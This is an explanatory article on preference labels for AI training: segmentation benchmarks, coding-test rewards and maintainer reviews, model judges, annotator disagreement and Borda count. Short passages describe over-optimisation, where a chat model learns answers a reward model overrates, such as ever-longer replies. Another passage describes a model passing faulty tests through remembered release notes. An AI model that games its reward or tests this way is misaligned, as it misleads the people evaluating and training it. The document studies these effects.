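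To see how often people agreed with the program, Jang and colleagues asked 20 participants to judge 30 pairs each. They divided the pairs by margin into three groups, each representing a third of the comparisons in training.

| Margin between the two overlap scores | Share of judgements that matched the program |
|---|---|
| 0.18 or more (easy) | 0.967 |
| 0.04 to 0.18 (medium) | 0.953 |
| Below 0.04 (hard) | 0.840 |
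| All pairs | 0.920 |

The difference between easy and medium pairs could be chance, but the drop on hard pairs is real. (Neither 0.967 nor 0.953 is a possible share of 200 judgements. All the figures would fit 150 per group, so the calculation may have left some judgements out.)

Even on the hard pairs, people matched the program more often than the crowd matched the scripted teacher in the first round of the walking study, where the rate was 58% to 75%. The walking figures compare majority votes and the mask figures compare single answers, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A more likely reason is that people judged the masks by nearly the same criterion the program used. They only had to decide which mask was closer to the object, and the overlap score measures that. In the walking study, each viewer had to decide what counted as better walking.

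The paper doesn't report whether participants saw the correct mask. If they did, the test mainly shows that people can tell which of two outlines is closer to a third. If they didn't, the 92% would be more impressive, because they had to recognise blood vessels in a retina or a particular species of bird themselves. The paper also doesn't report how often participants agreed with each other, so the 16% disagreement on hard pairs could come from people misjudging a tiny difference or having a reason to prefer masks like B.

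### Errors placed on close calls

Jang and colleagues then tested how much disagreement on close calls would affect training. They corrupted the computed labels only on pairs with a margin below a threshold. The table shows the results for the highest threshold, 0.15. The scores are the average overlap on new images across 18 datasets, multiplied by 100.

| Labels on pairs with a margin below 0.15 | Score after training |
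|---|---|
| Correct | 45.9 |
| Decided by a coin flip | 44.1 |
| Reversed | 42.4 |
| (No training at all) | 35.3 |

A third of all pairs have margins below 0.04 and two-thirds have margins below 0.18, so the program reversed between a third and two-thirds of the labels. The model still kept about two-thirds of its improvement. People disagreed with the program on only 8% of judgements, so their disagreement should do much less harm than these reversals.

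Which labels are wrong seems to matter more than how many are. Reversing 20% of labels at random lowered the score by about 2.6 points. The coin flips made roughly 17% to 33% of labels wrong but lowered the score by only 1.8 points. When two masks are almost equally good, learning from the slightly worse one does the model little harm.

The average hides a drop on the agriculture and biology datasets, where reversing the close calls left the model at 35.3, below the 36.4 it scored without training.

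The experiment also lacks a control run with random labels. Part of the training copies the preferred mask at pixels outside the compared region where the model is already confident, and this part alone raised the score to 40.5. This copying might help even if the labels were wrong. The offline walker dataset, where a policy did well with every reward set to zero, shows why such a control is useful.

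No model in the study was trained on human labels. The high match rate and the corrupted-label results suggest that human labels would work about as well as computed ones, at least when success is measured by overlap. Computed labels still aren't useful outside a benchmark, because the program needs the correct mask to produce them, and anyone who has that mask can train on it directly. Training directly on the correct masks gave 46.7 under the same short schedule and 53.2 under a longer one.

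### Passing tests as a reward

For software, the reference is a set of tests, which are small programs that programmers write to run the code and check whether it behaves as expected. In open-source projects, anyone can propose a change, called a pull request. Maintainers review it and decide whether to merge it into the code.

The benchmark SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems taken from such projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark grades a change. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass on the old code and should keep passing, which shows that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model solves a problem only if every test passes.

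Software tests can also provide a verifiable reward for training, in place of a check against a known final answer. Preference labels computed from this reward treat two passing code changes as tied, even if one is clear and the other is tangled and hard to maintain. Pass/fail results also give no margin between two changes, whereas the overlap score for image masks shows when a pair is close.

### What reviewers reject

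METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with human judgement. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's changes passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 changes by hand, and none was ready to merge.

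Only four of those 15 changes had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two were badly written in other ways. One didn't do its main job properly even though it passed. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four. The changes that passed had about as many problems outside their main function as those that failed, so the test results gave little information about those problems. However, four changes is a very small sample, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers.

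The larger study, METR (2026), fixed the second problem. Four maintainers of three well-known Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, without being told who or what had written them. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers reviewed each one as they would a real proposal, except that they ignored missing tests and couldn't run the project's automatic checks.

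The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged in the past, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for inconsistency among reviewers, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a rate of 34% counted as 50%. This adjustment reduced the average gap between the test score and the acceptance rate from 35 percentage points to 24. Even then, about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

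The 68% comes from 47 changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Some of the 32% disagreement may reflect the artificial set-up or a change in standards since the original decision. Even so, a computed label that perfectly copied one past merge decision would disagree with a maintainer fairly often.

The maintainers rejected changes for poor code quality, for breaking other code and for failing to solve the problem. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, test scores rose substantially but acceptance hardly rose, because many attempts that would once have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for code quality.

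The agents in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable code. Better instructions might have removed many of the complaints, and the newest model in the study was over a year old by December 2026.

Test failures were more reliable than passes. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes covering 27 tasks and found a valid change for only one task. They weren't asked to compare pairs, but this suggests that a label that ranks a passing change above a failing one will usually be right. Most of the differences the tests miss are between two passing changes, which the tests score as a tie.

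### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI found more wrongful failures, though it looked where they were most likely. In February 2026 it audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem asked for type hints in diagrams, but its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned. A working solution with any other name failed.
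- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description didn't ask for. One came from a change that had fixed three bugs, and the model received the description of only one.
- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other faults.

These 82 problems make up 16% of the whole benchmark, so at least that share is faulty, even if every problem outside the audit was sound. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. METR's result of one task in 27 is consistent with either figure, because a sample that small can't rule out a rate as high as 19%.

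Faulty tests can reward the wrong ability. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered nearly impossible. For one of these, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of a later version. A computed label would rank that solution above an equally good one from a model that hadn't seen the notes. A reviewer who knew only the bug report would have no reason to prefer it.

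OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. Some have the same overly strict tests, and others have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. Human reviewers identified weak coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while a review led by AI agents found it in 4.1%.

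Each of these faults makes a test give the wrong result about whether the code works. Engineers can fix them by accepting any function name, removing checks that the description doesn't justify and adding missing ones. But a perfect test of whether code works would still pass three of the four changes that METR's researchers found unfit to merge in 2025. The problems with those three were in documentation, formatting and the agent's own tests, which a test of the code's behaviour doesn't measure.

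### Writing the reviewer's standards down

One reply is that programs can also check these other qualities if someone writes them down. Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent, built the benchmark FrontierCode to do this. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, along with the criteria a change must meet before they would merge it. A change that fails any "blocker" criterion scores zero. If it passes them all, other criteria, such as readability, add to its score.

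Several of the checks address the faults OpenAI found. A language model can adapt the tests to the names a solution uses, so the `get_annotation` problem shouldn't arise. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail. Others limit which files a change may touch. For qualities that ordinary tests can't measure, a language model checks the change against a written criterion.

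In one task, the agent had to send every warning in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of a long warning through it and wrote the other lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of behaviour can't detect the difference. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line will go to the new place and the rest will still go to the error output. The maintainer had made sending every warning through the function a condition of passing, so the solution failed.

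Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer misjudged solutions than on SWE-Bench Pro. This is good evidence that careful criteria can remove many errors, though Cognition did the measuring and SWE-Bench Pro is a weak baseline. They don't report how often a maintainer who hadn't written the criteria would reach the same verdict on a new solution. They acknowledge that choosing the blockers is subjective. In the warning example, for instance, another maintainer might merge the change and ask for a tidier version later.

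Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one place and similar code has the same bug, the agent should fix both. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores combine blockers with weighted criteria, so they are not the share of changes a maintainer would merge. The tasks also became larger, so stricter criteria may account for only part of the drop.

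Written criteria record human judgement more than they replace it. Each of the 150 tasks in the first version took its author over 40 hours, for a total of at least 6,000 hours. Once the criteria for a task exist, a program can grade any number of solutions to it with little extra effort, but somebody has to decide again what matters for each new task.

METR suggested in 2025 that language models might judge such qualities well enough to supply a training reward, which would avoid most of this work. Neither METR nor Cognition trained one model on test results and another on maintainers' verdicts, so their studies show how far the two standards differ but not how differently the resulting models would behave.

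### Merging is an imperfect standard too

Merge decisions also depend on more than code quality. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 fixes proposed by AI agents. Many of the unmerged fixes had failing tests or were incomplete, but workflow and timing also affected the decisions. A program trained on these decisions would treat a good fix submitted at the wrong time as a bad one.

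Maintainers can also be too lenient. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' attempts to make software run faster and found no link between including a test and getting merged. For most of the merged fixes that included tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them was not evidence of a speedup. FrontierCode's check on the agent's own tests is designed to catch this kind of failure. Cognition also found that merged code wasn't always a reliable reference. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project had accepted, and in one case the accepted change contained a security hole.

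Reviewers may also care who wrote the code. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 79.5% of respondents said they would probably accept a human's added tests without further explanation if the automatic checks passed, compared with 61.5% for an AI's. The true effect of authorship is probably smaller than this gap, because the question about AI always came second and was worded differently. METR avoided the issue by hiding the author, which is sensible for comparing code. But a maintainer who has to answer for the code later may have good reason to want an explanation, and tests can't show whether one is available.

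## Simulated annotators for chat models

A chat question such as whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift has no task reward from which to compute a preference label, because its answers can't be tested the way a code change can. Researchers who want automatic labels for such questions therefore usually ask another language model, called a model judge, which of two answers is better.

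A model judge's label is a computed label, because no person compares the two responses. Like a scripted teacher's label, it can train a reward model through the Bradley-Terry formula, and it gives a single verdict even when people would disagree. A scripted teacher applies a rule that an engineer wrote and anyone can read, while a model judge's standard comes from its prompt and from training on huge amounts of human writing. The model judge can therefore take account of tone or clarity without a formula for either. But its verdict can change with the wording of the prompt or the order of the two responses, and nobody can read the rule behind it.

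### Thirteen simulated annotators

The best-known early test of such labels is *AlpacaFarm* (2023). Dubois, Li and colleagues at Stanford wanted to find out cheaply which training methods work, so that developers could then use the best ones with human labels.

AlpacaFarm used a pool of 13 simulated annotators. Five ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Their prompts differed in format and in the number of worked examples, and two told GPT-4 to prefer long or short answers. To imitate people's inconsistency, AlpacaFarm also reversed about a quarter of the training labels at random.

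A thousand of these labels cost $6, compared with $300 for crowdworkers. Before the coin flips, the pool agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, about as often as another crowdworker did (66%). Both rates are low, since guessing would give 50%. The coin flips lower the pool's rate to about 57%.

Dubois and colleagues also screened the crdworkers, keeping the 16 of 34 applicants who agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of test questions. They later removed one whose labels matched GPT-4's only about half the time. That person may have been clicking at random, but removing people for disagreeing with a model judge also raises the judge's measured agreement with humans.

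To compare how training methods rank under simulated and human labels, AlpacaFarm trained a small chat model with several methods, once with simulated labels and once with human labels. The table gives win rates, the share of test questions on which judges preferred the model's answer to Davinci003's. Simulated annotators judged the models trained on simulated labels, and people judged those trained on human labels.

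| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model (PPO) | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Reward model picks the best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Training on answers the reward model picked | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Training directly on the preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Starting model, no preference labels | 36.7% | 44.3% |

The four methods that used preference labels came out in the same order both times, which is encouraging, but four methods make a small test. Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98, but that figure includes systems they hadn't trained on preferences, such as GPT-4 at the top and an untuned model at the bottom, which almost any judge would place correctly.

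### The judge that was too consistent

A reward model only estimates what people want. As training pushes its scores up, the answers usually improve at first. Eventually the chat model starts to produce answers that the reward model overrates, so the scores keep rising while people like the answers less. Researchers call this over-optimisation. For example, AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers chose the longer answer 62% of the time, so a reward model could learn to reward length itself. Training can then keep making answers longer after the extra length stops helping the reader.

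With human labels, win rates in AlpacaFarm rose and then fell as optimisation continued. The noisy pool reproduced this pattern, but win rates under a single GPT-4 judge with one fixed prompt did not fall. A researcher who relied on that judge would have optimised for too long. They would also have concluded that picking the best of 1,024 answers was much better than PPO, although people ranked PPO higher.

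The likely reason is that inconsistent labels produce a less accurate reward model, which has more errors for training to exploit. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one label differed from the majority of three others. The rate was 35% for people, 43% for the noisy pool, 26% for the pool without coin flips and 10% for the single GPT-4 judge.

Using many models and prompts was not enough to cause over-optimisation. In a follow-up test, the pool of 13 without added noise showed no decline, whereas a single GPT-4 judge with added noise seemed to show one. The researchers tried several noise levels and chose the lowest that produced a decline, so the resemblance to human data is partly due to tuning. In the main comparison, the single GPT-4 judge also scored the models trained on its own labels, so people might have seen a decline that its scores didn't show.

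Random label flips imitate only one kind of human variability. Like the flips in robot benchmarks, they are equally likely on every pair, while people disagree on some pairs and agree on others. The flips can reproduce the damage that inconsistent labels do to a reward model, but they contain no information about what people disagree on.

The more realistic simulation also trained a worse chat model. When people judged the results, PPO had a win rate of 55% with human labels, 50% with labels from the single GPT-4 judge and 43% with labels from the noisy pool, compared with 44% for the starting model. The simulated annotators' ratings had shown a ten-point gain for PPO trained on the noisy labels, but people saw no gain. AlpacaFarm's noisy labels were therefore useful for choosing a method but not for training the final model.

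AlpacaFarm's judges are now old, but newer ones don't always reproduce human rankings either. *DSArena* (2026) compared human votes on data-science agents with the verdicts of three model judges, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, on the same 500 pairs. The rankings matched only loosely. The judges gave more weight than people did to statistical justification and less to clear charts and presentation.

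Agreement also depends on which people a study asks. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts and below 0.1 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined scores were reliable, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the difference, and the experts predicted those scores no better than the judge did.

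### A label taken from the instructions

*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) creates labelled pairs to test whether model judges score customer-service agents properly. A program runs the same customer request twice with different hidden instructions. For friendliness, it might tell the agent to be cold in one run and warm in the other. The program then labels the warm run as better based on those instructions rather than a judge's opinion.

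An agent might not follow its instructions, so two small language models then compare the runs without seeing those instructions. If either model's choice differs from the label, the program discards the pair and may try again. This produced 1,000 pairs covering friendliness, clarity and whether the agent resolved the request, for less than $24.

These tasks have a task reward, which checks, for example, whether the agent made the right changes to a database, but both runs earned the same reward in 84% of the pairs. Among the friendliness pairs where the rewards differed, the friendlier run scored higher 29 times and lower 23 times, which is no better than chance.

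Six people from the researchers' company then judged 150 pairs, split evenly between two panels of three. The panel majority agreed with the label on 73% of all pairs and on 85% of the 104 that passed both model checks. Nearly all of this increase came from the first check. Of the ten pairs that only the second check rejected, the panel majority agreed with the label on eight.

Chang and colleagues also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They then replaced one person on each panel with the computed label and recalculated alpha, averaging over which person they replaced.

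| Pairs | Three people | Two people and the label |
|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.350 | 0.372 |
| The 104 that passed both checks | 0.383 | 0.496 |

On all 150 pairs, two people gave the same answer about 68% of the time, and a person and the label did so about 69% of the time. After model judges removed the pairs whose labels they disagreed with, these rates were about 69% and 78%. Nearly all of the label's advantage therefore appeared only after filtering.

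### A shared answer or a consistent one

The panels split two to one on 49% of the unfiltered pairs. Chang and colleagues read the higher alpha as a sign that the label gives "a more consistent central consensus" than individual people do. Their reading would be right if one run in each pair really is better and people sometimes fail to notice, because the label would then be a better estimate of the answer people share.

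Adding the label to the panel can also raise alpha when people have different standards. Suppose that on every pair, 70% of people prefer one run and 30% prefer the other. Two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time. A label that always sides with the larger group agrees with a person 70% of the time, so adding it raises alpha. The calculation is the same whether the 30% made a mistake or wanted something else, such as a short reply instead of a thorough one. If they wanted something else, a high alpha shows that the label is consistent but doesn't show that people agree.

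A researcher could test this directly by showing the same people the same pairs again some weeks later. If careless mistakes caused the splits, people would contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other. If different standards caused them, each person would mostly repeat their earlier answer. A researcher could also point out what the minority may have missed and see whether they change their minds. Chang and colleagues did not run either test.

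Alpha was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three people rated themselves certain and 0.270 on the rest, so some of the disagreement came from doubt. But an alpha of 0.545 means that a panel split on about a third of the pairs where everyone was certain. Those people may have had different standards, or some may have missed something in a long conversation.

Asking about separate qualities of an answer can help distinguish these explanations. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven people compare pairs of answers both overall and on qualities such as how specific each answer was. On 21 cases chosen because model judges disagreed about them, two people agreed on the better answer 58% of the time but on the separate qualities 93% of the time. They mostly saw the same differences but weighed them differently, which supports the different-standards explanation, though 21 hand-picked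 cases can't show how common this is.

Larger collections of human labels support the same conclusion. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why people disagreed in two sets of chat comparisons. Length played a part in roughly 40% of the disagreements the researchers classified, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% in one set and 24% in the other. The researchers inferred these causes without asking the annotators, and they often disagreed with each other about which causes applied. Still, carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the annotators' disagreements.

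*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) describes two ways a study can make model judges look better than people. One is to measure a judge's agreement with the pooled human label but a person's agreement with another individual, which is a harder standard. The other is to choose examples selectively. When both were corrected for, people did better than the judges overall on all three benchmarks tested. AlpacaFarm avoided the unequal comparison by measuring a person and the simulated pool against the same kind of majority. PADMÉ doesn't use a pooled label for its alpha figures, but its filter is a form of selection, so the unfiltered 0.372 is the fairer measure of how its basic labels compare with a person's.

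### Can a model predict the split?

A model judge could be useful even where people disagree if it predicted the disagreement, for example by estimating that 60% of people would prefer the first answer. Judges that only pick a winner don't give such an estimate. Zhang and colleagues tested a widely used judging prompt that allows ties. In one of their datasets, the judge picked a winner on 73% of pairs where people agreed on the better answer and 74% of pairs where they disagreed.

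Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models directly for the percentage of annotators who would choose a label. They tested models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, emotions in online posts and the helpfulness of chat answers. Asking for a percentage worked much better than asking the same model ten times and counting its answers, so repeated answers from one model are a poor substitute for answers from many people.

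They also compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason at length through training on problems with verifiable rewards, and the smaller models in the family learned from its outputs. The table shows how far the average prediction was from the true share of votes on chat answers people disagreed about. The models saw no example labels.

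| Kind of model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Chat model, answering at once | 27 points |
| Chat model, told to reason step by step first | 20 points |
| Model trained to reason | 24 points |

Chat models that reasoned step by step had lower average errors on contested items than the reasoning-trained models across all five datasets. Ni and colleagues conclude that reasoning training harms the ability to model disagreement. The comparison with chat models that answered at once is less clear, because the reasoning-trained models did better on four of the five datasets without example labels but on only one with them.

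The reasoning-trained models' weakness may come from training on problems with one correct answer. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which the two kinds of model differed. The reasoning-trained model usually assumed everyone would apply the labelling guidelines the same way, while the chat model more often considered that people have different backgrounds. Making the reasoning-trained models think for longer did not reliably help.

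All three average errors in the table are larger than those from answering "50%" every time. The researchers had chosen contested items on which the minority held between a third and half of the votes, so that answer would never be off by more than 17 points. Small models fine-tuned on thousands of human votes were off by only 9 to 11 points, but they may have learned little more than to guess near the middle. On a random sample of chat answers, their predictions of where people would disagree had almost no correlation with the actual disagreement. The best language model's correlation was only 0.23.

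Reasoning before an answer can still bring a model closer to the spread of human answers. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on questions about short texts, with 100 people answering each question. The probabilities the models gave to the possible answers were usually closer to people's votes after reasoning than before. This doesn't contradict Ni and colleagues, because it compares each reasoning model's answers before and after reasoning, not reasoning models with chat models.

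Chen and colleagues then gave each model reasoning written by the other models. On one set of questions, the reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variation in how often the top answer was right, but which model read the text accounted for 83% of the variation in how closely the probabilities matched people's votes. Reasoning mostly determined the top answer and had much less influence on how the model divided the remaining probability.

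Models seem to have some information about which questions divide people. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), they chose "hard to say" more often when three human annotators disagreed. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) found that one model, Gemini-3, reasoned longer about items on which people's answers varied more, with a correlation of 0.50. Combining several models' answers brought their spread closer to that of people's answers, but the match was still worse than between two groups of people.

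Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) tested two model judges on health chatbots. The judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with people's scores. *LLMAdBench* (2026) took a majority vote of eight judges on advertising in chat answers, and the vote predicted people's choices less well than one small model trained on human preferences.

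Reward models can learn something about disagreement if researchers keep each person's vote. Zhang and colleagues tested how well reward models ranked pairs of answers that divided annotators above other pairs, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every vote separately. Models that predicted a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score did better, at 0.55 to 0.65. Training them required several people's votes on the same answers, which a single label from a model judge can't supply.

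## When people want different things

Suppose 100 people compare two clips of the mug robot. In clip A the robot is fast, and in clip B it is gentle. Sixty people value A one point above B. The other forty own fragile mugs and value B ten points above A.

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B by 1 point, and 40% prefer B to A by 10 points. A majority vote picks A, but B has the higher average value, because A's average advantage over B is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 points. Neither answer is automatically right. Averaging protects people who have a lot to lose, but it assumes that a point means the same to everyone, and it gives more influence to anyone who exaggerates.

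The computed label is A if the task reward measures speed, and B if the reward includes a large enough penalty for rough handling. In both cases, the program records one clip as better with full certainty. The label does not show that people were split 60 to 40, or that one side cared ten times as much.

Human labels lose the same information if researchers keep only the majority answer. If they train on every vote instead, the reward model scores A 0.41 above B, the gap for which the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a 60–40 split. That gap preserves the split on this pair, but it could equally represent a mild preference shared by everybody. The votes also don't record how strongly each person prefers one option. If the forty valued B only half a point above A, the votes would be identical, but the average would favour A by 0.4.

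### Hidden context and Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. In the mug example, the hidden context is whether a person owns fragile mugs. It can also be a passing mood or the instructions a labeller received.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Training on their preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly benefits most users but greatly harms the students who need the money.

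Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary preference learning ranks options by a voting rule called Borda count. An option's Borda count is its average share of the vote against the $n-1$ other options:

$$\text{Borda}(a)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b)$$

The proof assumes unlimited votes, pairs drawn evenly from all the options, and a reward model that can assign any scores. With only two clips, Borda count agrees with the majority, but adding a third clip can change the result. Suppose clip C is a slightly worse version of the gentle clip B, so everyone prefers B to C. The sixty rank the clips A, B, C, and the forty rank them B, C, A.

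| Clip | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fast) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (gentle) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (gentle, slightly worse) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model now ranks B first, although A beats both other clips in a direct vote. The Bradley-Terry formula fitted to these votes predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but 60% prefer A.

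B also happens to have the higher average value. If C were a slightly worse version of A, A would win with a Borda count of 80%. The outcome depends on which other clips people compared, not on how strongly they prefer one clip to another.

Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the sixty pretend to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 40% and A wins. If only majority answers were kept, A would win without any lying, because it would beat both B and C outright.

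*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise warns that Borda count can reject an option that beats every other one head to head. It also cautions against taking the comparison with elections too literally, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chat model can produce endless different answers and changes as it trains.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that ordinary preference learning still ranks options by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of well-behaved random variation to every option. Careless mistakes may come close to meeting this condition, but fragile mugs don't, because they change the value of some clips much more than others. No method that uses only which option people chose can always recover the ranking by average value.

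### Scores with a spread

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the model learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each option, and predicts

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version divides the range into fixed score levels and learns a probability for each.

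Knowing the spread of an answer's scores lets a system choose cautiously. Suppose one answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3. The second has the higher mean, but its lowest 1% of scores fall below about −4, compared with 0.8 for the first, so a system designed to avoid bad outcomes would choose the first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public set of chat comparisons in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reward model's training data didn't show which of the two each labeller had judged. The researchers measured hidden context with $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the answers explain. With the mean-and-spread version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower value for the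 combined labels showed that the method had detected more than one standard in them.

They then used prompts designed to trick a chat model into giving a harmful answer, and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The last column shows how often each model agreed with people about which of two answers to an ordinary question was more helpful.

| Reward model | Labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
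|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Fixed score levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed score levels, judged by the lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution did not help by itself, since 32.1% is worse than 25.1%. The improvement came from judging each answer by the bottom of its range. This is also a way to settle disputes, since it nearly gives a veto to whoever likes an answer least. The experiment didn't train a chat model on the reward models. It also tested a split between two sets of instructions, which is probably sharper than most splits between people answering the same question.

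### Asking the same person twice

A wide spread of scores could mean that people want different things or that they answer carelessly. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous either-or votes aren't enough to distinguish these cases. For example, a 60–40 vote fits all three populations below.

| Population | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees |
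|---|---|---|
| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 48% | 0% |
| Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 48% | 48% |
| 20% always choose A, 80% have no preference and guess | 48% | 40% |

The difference between the two columns measures the lasting part of the disagreement. It is 48 points in the first population, zero in the second and 8 in the third. A "no preference" button would then show how many people are guessing. A developer might serve the two groups in the first population differently, average out the errors in the second, and stop asking the question in the third.

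Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data, and their proof assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make their preferences look more stable than they are.

If researchers have stored only majority labels, they can still measure disagreement by showing the pairs to people again. Relabeling with the scripted teacher won't show any disagreement, because it gives each pair the same label every time and there is no second judge to compare it with. Its labels therefore look like those of a unanimous population, and researchers can find the split only by collecting labels from people.

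Some of what looks like disagreement between people is evidently inconsistency in one person's judgments over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared chat answers and judged some of the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, this difference could be chance, but it is in the expected direction.

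### Opinions made up on the spot

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* to argue that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. If so, researchers who preserve every disagreement would also preserve some that are side effects of the questionnaire.

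The researchers describe a person who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a standard friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified 44 cases in which somebody had given identical content scores at least 15 points apart. In 57% of these cases, they saw no plausible basis for any preference. In another 32%, they thought the person had switched between reasonable ways of judging. These percentages describe only cases selected for inconsistency, and the researchers inferred the causes themselves.

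In a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two wordings of the same request, the ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. This is a serious result for anyone who assumes that errors cancel out. The more consistent half of the annotators also gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. (The abstract presents this as the effect of filtering. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would move the overall average by only about half as much.)

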